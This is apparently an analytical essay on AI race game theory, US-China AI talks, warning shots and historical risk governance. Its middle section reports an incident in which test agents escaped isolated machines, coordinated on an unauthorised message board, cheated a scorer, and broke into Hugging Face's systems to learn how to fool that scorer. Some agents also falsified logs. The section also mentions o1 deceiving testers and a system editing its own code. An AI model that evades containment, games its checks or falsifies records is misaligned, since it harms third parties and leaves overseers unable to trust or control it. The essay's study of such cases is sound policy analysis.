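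The paper's abstract says that danger rises as teams know more, but its detailed results show that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Adding teams can also lower the risk slightly when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

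The finding about information complicates the case for making AI companies more open. Every developer can see from published test scores how close its rivals are. But a company can reveal how careful it is without revealing how capable its next model will be, and openness about its precautions may build trust. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could get in the way of agreements.

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with a single winner, in which a team gains exactly as much speed as it gives up in safety. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat, which matters a great deal for a government choosing between a foreign victory and human extinction.

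### When each side would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that Miller used the wrong game-theoretic model. They granted, as supporters of a race usually assume, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. On these assumptions, they argued, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state that is ahead. A rival might attack its datacentres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers' survival if they lost control of it. And whoever did control it could overthrow their own government.

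On this view, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Katzke and Futerman called the situation a trust dilemma, and it is also known as an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their description only if the second player's payoff comes first.)

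Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better when *p* is more than one-ninth, or about 11%.

That low figure depends on the chosen payoffs. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the lone racer got 11, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the states would be back in Miller's prisoner's dilemma. Restraint can be the better choice only if a state prefers shared restraint to racing alone and trusts its rival enough.

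*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers shared restraint. In its model, two states can each race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. Pausing removes that danger but slows the state down. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth minus *C*. When the winner takes everything, losing safely to the rival is worth 0. For two equally capable states with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas give these results.

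| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | A state's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Do whatever the rival does |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

If the rival pauses, racing is no longer worthwhile once the drop in value from a safe defeat to a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. For anyone who thinks human extinction is far worse than foreign domination, the ratio is already above that threshold. The thresholds are lower when defeat is less terrible, falling to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of a victory. Lower enmity has a similar effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

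When one state has a large lead, it gives up less by pausing, but its rival is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both race or both pause. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races. In that range the rival races even if the leader pauses, because the pause gives it a chance to catch up.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be made safe. The paper presents its findings as support for a moratorium, but in its equations, when two states both pause, one of them still wins, which supports a slow and careful race more than a ban. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once.

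More importantly, leaders act on their own estimate of *C*. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called AI almost entirely good, with some bad elements that need careful handling, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A leader with that view may well think he is in Miller's game, and if so he will race, even if the true danger makes it an assurance game.

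### What verification adds

Katzke and Futerman gave an example of how fear can lead two states to race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. A government that wants only to survive will build the system.

An agreement that China could easily break would leave the 20% almost unchanged, but if monitoring brought it below 10%, holding back would become the safer choice. Verification changes what each side believes about the other, not how good or bad each outcome is. That helps in an assurance game, where those beliefs are the obstacle. It helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that knew its rival was holding back would still want to race. To deter it, the rival would also have to be able to detect a breach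 and respond before the cheat had won.

Katzke and Futerman therefore think that imperfect checks could be good enough. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous datacentres, which other countries can observe from outside, for instance by satellite. Independent auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips could provide more evidence.

Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who concluded that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. The best candidates for arms control are weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that aren't yet in use throughout the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman argue that an unfinished superintelligence project would meet both.

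Katzke and Futerman's case looks weaker in late 2026 than when they made it. They had in mind a distinct project, but the most capable models now come from companies that sell access to them across the economy. An inspector would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from work on next year's commercial product. They also acknowledged that detection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or get the same result with much less computing power.

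They expected enforcement to matter little, since no state would gain by cheating. They quote a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike. The disagreement is about whether every government will come to see the danger in the same way. A government that thinks the risk is small does have something to gain by cheating, and good monitoring will only reveal the cheating to the others.

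### How much time the leaders have

In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained why a six-week delay to the company's next model was substantial. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

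Amodei isn't a neutral observer, because he wants laws that would bind his competitors as well as his own company. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI, and says they have a substantial advantage in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier models. His estimates of the leads still give some idea of how cautious each competitor can be.

To put these leads into Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose that taking complete precautions would make a project two years slower than taking none. The two-year figure is invented. A lead of three months is then a *d* of 0.125, and a lead of six to 12 months is a *d* of 0.25 to 0.5. With an enmity of 0.5, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival could maintain a safety level of only 0.25. A country six to 12 months ahead could maintain a level between 0.5 and 1.

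If Amodei is right about the leads, an American company that wants to be careful has more to fear at first from other American companies than from China. The US government would not need a treaty to deal with this domestic competition. A law that slowed every American developer equally would let them use some of the country's lead over China to work on safety, though President Trump opposes binding rules. Without such a law, a company that slows down alone may lose its place within months, and the technology may arrive almost as soon anyway.

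The US lead over China limits how long American developers can slow down to be cautious. Once they had used up six to 12 months of that lead, they would need either China to slow down too or a way to stay further ahead.

The United States has tried to stay ahead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department limited remote access to some of them, and two Chinese ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Such controls may increase the lead, *d*, but they may also increase enmity, *e*. In the model, if a policy raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

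The US lead may also be too small to discourage China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Trump administration calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because it prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI.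 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it in November.

The experts VOA interviewed expected a system for reporting incidents but no comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Before leaving for China, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted them to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the channel for reporting incidents.

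Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for November. Bessent mentioned other safeguards on military use but did not describe how either country could check that the other was keeping to them.

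An agreement on military decisions could prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. It does very little about the AI race, because a country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still skimp on precautions when it trains its next model. Bessent himself said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

The incident channel could matter more for the race. If each government heard promptly about the other's accidents, both might come to see losing control as a worse outcome, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that change moves states from racing to restraint. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on.

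## Do institutions act on warnings, or only after a disaster?

An incident channel between Washington and Beijing will help only if governments act on what they hear through it. Political scientists have studied for decades why some alarming events lead to new laws and others don't. Much of this work builds on John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which he based on interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy.

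### How a shock becomes a law

Kingdon divided policymaking into three mostly independent streams (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). The problem stream contains the problems that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions that people have already worked out and are promoting. The politics stream consists of the party balance in government, the demands of interest groups and officials' sense of the national mood. A new law becomes possible when somebody connects a pressing problem to a ready solution while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called this usually short period a window of opportunity.

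A disaster can create an opportunity for policy change by making a neglected problem impossible to ignore. Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's loose idea of a "focusing event" measurable. He defined it as an event that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. A near miss can count under this definition. Birkland used the term "potential focusing events" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

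Two cases in Birkland's *After Disaster* show how differently disasters can affect policy. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spills for fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had much less effect. Birkland attributed this to the accident's intangible effects and an already highly polarised political debate. Oiled seabirds are easier to show on television than a partly melted reactor core. An AI system's escape from a test would also be hard to show, so it seems closer to the reactor accident than to the oil spill.

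A single event is often not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues report that opportunities for change tend to come after experience of a problem has built up over several events. School shootings in the United States get a lot of attention but seldom change the law, partly because rival campaigners promote competing accounts of the problem. Even when a law passes, it may only give existing agencies more money, without anyone checking whether their work is effective.

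In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland wrote that his earlier theory had been too mechanical in suggesting that disasters teach officials what the real problem is. He now thought that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". A large event also becomes a symbol, and each group gives it whatever meaning suits its goals. People who want a new law try to pass it while the public is still alarmed, and their opponents try to delay it until everyone can see what it would cost.

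### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that AI would never provide a moment when everyone agreed it was time to worry. He compared this to a building fire. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, since most alarms are false. But once the bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can walk out without fear of embarrassment, according to the passage quoted in Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?*

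Yudkowsky's essay drew on an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone acted 75% of the time, but those sitting with other people who stayed calm were much less likely to act. Yudkowsky concluded that they feared looking foolish more than wasting effort. He thought no breakthrough would serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, so people who insisted on waiting for one would "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case", a line that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes.

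Yudkowsky's point about embarrassment is weaker now than it was in 2017, because the heads of the leading developers talk about catastrophe in public and several senators from both parties want AI rules. But a fire alarm also signals what to do and when. Two officials can agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether to stop this year's models, and no event so far has settled that question.

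Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, later described another obstacle in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They named it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. According to *The Lemoine Effect*, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to justify the alarm, people have learned to ignore it. The supplement's examples include OpenAI's o1 model deceiving its testers and a research system from Sakana AI trying to edit its own code to get more time for a task. Neither incident was dangerous, and few people outside the field reacted.

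Another page of the supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, adds that people may draw the wrong lesson even from a real AI disaster. A system able to kill everyone would be too competent to make a clumsy attempt first, so any attack that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a bioweapon, developers could blame the terrorist, or say that a smarter chatbot would have recognised the request and refused. The argument depends on whether people can learn what they need to know about strong systems from the failures of weak ones, the question that divided Wei Dai and Paul Christiano. If they can't, a disaster could lead to the last-minute scramble that Dai predicted, with plenty of effort going into the wrong kind of safety.

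Events have tested the Lemoine effect, the idea that early false alarms about AI lead people to ignore later ones. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that when AI systems next tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". Eleven months later OpenAI's agents did escape, and it was news for weeks, so the earlier false alarms had not led everyone to ignore this one.

### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

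In 2026, some supporters of a halt to frontier AI proposed eight conditions for predicting which warning shots would lead to effective action.

- Likely: the event could plausibly happen.
- Timely: it happens while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough for society to notice a change, so that people don't get used to it by degrees.
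- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what its audience thought possible.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development, so that they don't simply ask for more AI.
- Response available: somebody well placed already has a workable policy to offer.

They applied the first seven to several kinds of event but left out the eighth, because it depends on how well people have prepared rather than on the event itself.

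A pandemic that someone created with AI's help would be shocking, sudden and unexpected, but people might never find out that AI was involved. Scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus designed with a chatbot's help might look like a natural one. The chatbot's provider might have deleted the conversations or prefer to conceal them. A severe outbreak could also take up all of governments' attention while AI development continued. Afterwards, people would probably want more AI to detect the next virus and design vaccines against it.

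Military uses of AI also make poor warnings, but for other reasons. The American armed forces began developing the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to analyse sensor data and find targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Most of its work is secret and it has spread gradually, so the public has had no single moment to react to. Armed robots are more frightening to watch, but they are popular in Ukraine because the country presents them as a way to lose machines instead of soldiers. If AI suddenly made one country's drones far better than everyone else's, generals elsewhere would be more likely to demand the same software than a ban.

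A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies seems more likely to prompt action, because it would affect daily life and investigators could often show that AI was involved. In past attacks, disruption seems to have impressed people more than technical skill. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of the Colonial Pipeline company, which shut down its pipeline as a precaution, and Americans queued for petrol. The 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more sophisticated, but few people outside the security world remember it. But cyberattacks are already common, so another may surprise nobody, and companies can argue that the best defence against AI hackers is better AI.

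The test's inventors concluded that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. This is plausible, but a list of eight conditions makes failure look more likely than it is. If, for illustration, each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met and all eight were necessary, only about 17% of warning shots would succeed. Over five such events, the chance of at least one success would be about 60%. Real events wouldn't be independent, because an argument used to dismiss the first might work as well on the fifth. But DeLeo and colleagues' point about accumulated experience suggests that each event can also make the next one more effective.

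The backlash condition is also debatable, because it assumes that the right response is to restrain AI development. Someone who thinks compulsory security standards and independent testing would be enough could call a response adequate even if nobody turned against AI.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case to which these conditions can be applied. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and obtained internal data and credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. It had informed law enforcement, but did not yet know that the agents were OpenAI's.

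According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The test ran on computers meant to be isolated from the internet. Starting on 8 July, agents found a way out. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems because they expected to find material that would help them with the test.

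OpenAI had already received several warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a test; the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software service, and shut it down |
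| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 19 July | Staff detected suspicious activity inside the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

About eight weeks passed between the first of these warnings and containment. On 5 July OpenAI's staff reacted to a warning within a day and repaired the flaws they had found. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that the agents were cooperating, and within a day of the tests resuming, the agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

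According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders.

OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also let in two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment from the company.

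About 1,300 transcripts show what agents did between 7 and 13 July, and include the agents' written reasoning. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reported that around 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours of the board's first message, the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then worried that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for using it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

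Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Others looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although the ones the investigators saw were easy to spot.

Opinions differ on how frightening this was. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt likewise found that agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. This counts against the idea that the agents were plotting to escape human control. It is less reassuring about the future, because a strong drive to complete a task was enough to make them do harm without any hostile motive. OpenAI found that its training may have strengthened that drive, since agents had sometimes earned rewards after breaking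 rules to get a result.

### How the breach scores

No investigator has applied the eight conditions to the Hugging Face case. The grades below are the author's own.

| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened, and Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during tests |
| Timely | Uncertain | People regained control, but AI may soon automate much of AI research, which would leave little time to respond |
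| Visceral | Fail | It injured nobody and interrupted no service that most people use |
| Sudden | Pass | Five days separated Hugging Face's announcement from OpenAI's |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | The industry had forecast AI attackers, but the number of agents working together surprised even one of the investigators |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | Both companies said that AI agents did it |
| Producing backlash | Uncertain | Officials opened inquiries, but Hugging Face concluded that defenders need capable AI of their own |
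| Response available | Uncertain | Ideas such as compulsory incident reports existed, but no strong law was ready to pass |

The breach had a considerable effect, even though three passes out of eight suggested it would have little. Members of Congress proposed bills, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and OpenAI paused some of its work on new models. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks two events did more than any others to build support in Congress for action on AI: the hacking of Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.

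This is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that institutions ignore every warning until it is too late. It also suggests that a warning shot need not be shocking if its audience is already worried. The oil spill and the nuclear accident had to alarm a whole nation, whereas a few hundred legislators and company executives can understand a technical report, or at least employ people who do.

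The breach revealed that OpenAI had a weak test environment, used training that rewarded rule-breaking, and didn't recognise what its own warnings meant. The company has published plans to deal with all three problems, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the plans will work. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood covered only the agents' behaviour around the attack, not the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the breach or its plans for repairs.

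A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of the investigators' report called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of American air accident investigators. The reader thought the law should require such access after serious incidents if companies wouldn't grant it voluntarily. METR has since called for independent root cause investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

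The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attributed long periods without change to "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). The breach weakened the developers' monopoly on AI safety, because outsiders saw records that would normally have stayed inside OpenAI. But the company still decided which records they saw and which questions they could ask. An independent investigator with legal powers would be a bigger change than another voluntary pause.

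Birkland usually looked for an event's effects over the following two years. For the breach, that period runs until July 2028, so by that measure it is too early to reach a final judgment about its effects.

### Preparing for the next shock

Wiblin doubts that the breach will be enough. He thinks the world needs at least a slower race while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test the models and check their work. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

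Wiblin guesses that changing Trump's mind or finding those votes will take another demonstration at least as shocking as the last. It might be a system that seeks power over a long period, an attack that cuts off services ordinary people depend on, or something much worse. He expects willingness to act to increase perhaps 10- or 100-fold in the following weeks. So he wants some people to write good laws now, while they have time to think, and to be ready to work 100-hour weeks when that demonstration happens.

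This is close to Kingdon's advice. A shock draws attention to a problem and changes the politics, but someone still has to write a good bill. Wiblin also expects the debate to change after a shock, because many of the legislators involved will know little about AI and a furious public may want AI companies to suffer. He thinks campaigners will rally around a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence". A bill that depends on fine technical distinctions might not survive that debate, but a slogan doesn't specify which training runs are illegal or who checks.

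Drafting laws in advance also has limits, because nobody knows what the next shock will be. A law written with escaped AI agents in mind might do nothing about an engineered virus. People who prepare for a shock may also be tempted to put off what they could achieve without one. Wiblin wants Congress to fund the government's AI testing centre and hold hearings without waiting for a shock.

A more serious worry is that a shock could make leaders speed up AI development. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Americans feared that the next one might carry a nuclear warhead. The government responded by trying to advance faster. Within a year Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which put large sums into science teaching, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled.

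An AI shock could go the same way, depending on whom people blame. An accident at one of a government's own laboratories could push it towards restraint. A Chinese AI attack on American power stations would be more likely to increase hostility and speed up the race. People who draft AI safety laws in advance will also be competing with hawks who have drafted plans for a faster race. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the attacks of September 2001, and used them to justify doing so even though Iraq had little to do with them.

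## What does the handling of earlier dangers show?

Muehlhauser counted asteroids among the dangers that governments had handled well and climate change among those they had handled badly. We need to know what made the difference before we can judge which one AI is more likely to resemble. Four other cases help explain the difference: the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, early genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and Covid-19.

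### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. They told policy-makers and the press as well as other scientists. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* quotes Molina as saying this was "the only way to ensure that society would take some measures".

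Governments agreed on the first treaty to protect the ozone layer before the most alarming evidence appeared. In March 1985, 28 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share information about CFCs and allowed the UN's environment programme to start negotiating limits. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, governments could act at once because they already had the convention, and 46 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

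The Montreal Protocol worked. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that countries have eliminated more than 99% of the substances it controls, and that scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade, but a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

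*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this success to a clear scientific consensus, substitute chemicals, and money and technology for poorer countries. Even with these advantages, 13 years passed between the discovery and a treaty limiting the harmful chemicals.

### Asteroids

In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomers then planned a systematic search for asteroids, and in 1994 they watched fragments of a comet leave dark scars on Jupiter, some as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set itself the Spaceguard target of finding, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe.

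NASA reached the target by about 2011, a few years late, and none of the large asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2005 Congress had set a harder target, which was to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, large enough to destroy a city or a region, by the end of 2020. NASA had found only about 40% by then. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft hit a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which showed that people could deflect one if they found it early enough.

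In the late 2000s, NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search. Nobody had to give up a profitable product, and no rival gained anything from American caution. The case shows that a government will deal with the risk of a rare catastrophe when doing so costs almost nothing, but may still fall behind when the next stage needs a more expensive telescope.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. They had planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but the scientist Robert Pollack objected, and Berg shelved the experiment. The following year a new method made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at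 Asilomar in California to decide how to continue safely.

Katja Grace's case study for MIRI, *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), found that every laboratory seems to have observed the halt. The National Institutes of Health made the resulting safety guidelines a condition of its funding. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines but followed them, often more strictly than universities did.

This is the best example of researchers restraining themselves over a speculative danger, but it is weak evidence that they could restrain themselves over a real one. The dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody knows whether the guidelines would have contained them. Grace considered how effective the guidelines would have needed to be. If a dangerous organism escaped about once a month, precautions that halved the chance of escape would be worth a lot against an organism that caused stomach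 aches, but would delay one that destroyed civilisation by only about a month.

Grace also doubted that the scientists would have stopped a whole field that looked seriously risky unless they had strong proof. They wanted to continue their experiments and keep outside regulators away. Several noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but worried about everyone else's. Pollack said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. On the last evening, a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt anyone. This frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day.

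The Future of Life Institute held its own conference at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up principles for AI. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that this conference also copied problematic features of the original, including limiting attendance to invited experts.

### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard saw the danger of nuclear weapons unusually early. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's conclusions about his efforts to reduce it. Szilard secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first bomb. He may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to interest the military in it, but the patent achieved neither aim.

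Szilard had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results. In March 1939, teams in New York and Paris confirmed that splitting an atom releases about two neutrons for each one absorbed, so one split could set off others. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, Szilard wanted to keep this quiet, but Enrico Fermi, who had done one of the experiments, thought they should publish. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back his paper. Grace concluded that its publication led several powers to start weapons programmes. Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered, because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

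Governments made a more ambitious attempt after the war. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to give an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more countries acquiring nuclear weapons, followed in 1968. One of the reviewed works argues that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading.

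It is hard to say how well all this has worked. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nine countries have them today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them within a decade or so. The total number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, still enough to kill a large part of humanity. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The number of weapons was already rising by March 2025, for the first time since the Cold War, according to *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (Glaser, 2025).

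### Climate change

Scientists began to see climate change as a potential problem in the early 1970s, but were unsure whether human activity would warm the planet or cool it. The UN's climate panel reported substantial warming from greenhouse gases in 1990, and by 2001 there was a strong consensus. Governments signed treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015. Yet the world now emits over 50% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than it did in 1990.

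The response to climate change has still achieved something. Subsidies and large-scale manufacturing made solar power far cheaper, and projections of warming by 2100 are lower than they were a decade ago. But projected warming remains far above the targets governments set, and most of the progress came after clean energy had become cheap.

MIRI thought in 2013 that climate change was weak evidence about AI, because its harm falls mainly on poor people in poor countries, so leaders have little personal reason to prevent it. That is a good reason not to treat failure on climate as proof that leaders will ignore a danger to themselves. The climate case is still relevant to how governments behave when restraint is expensive, as it would be under some proposals for AI.

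### Covid-19

From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza was the top risk on the UK's national risk register, the government's public list of emergencies to prepare for. The government had plenty of warning of a pandemic, but its preparations did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, wrote in its *Module 1 Report* that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

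British planners did consider new diseases other than flu. They used SARS as their model, which spread to several countries in 2003 before health authorities contained it, and assumed at worst around 200 deaths in the UK. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people there. The risk assessments repeatedly mentioned plans for an outbreak like SARS, but the government could produce no evidence of them, and Hallett was not satisfied that they had ever existed (The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?*).

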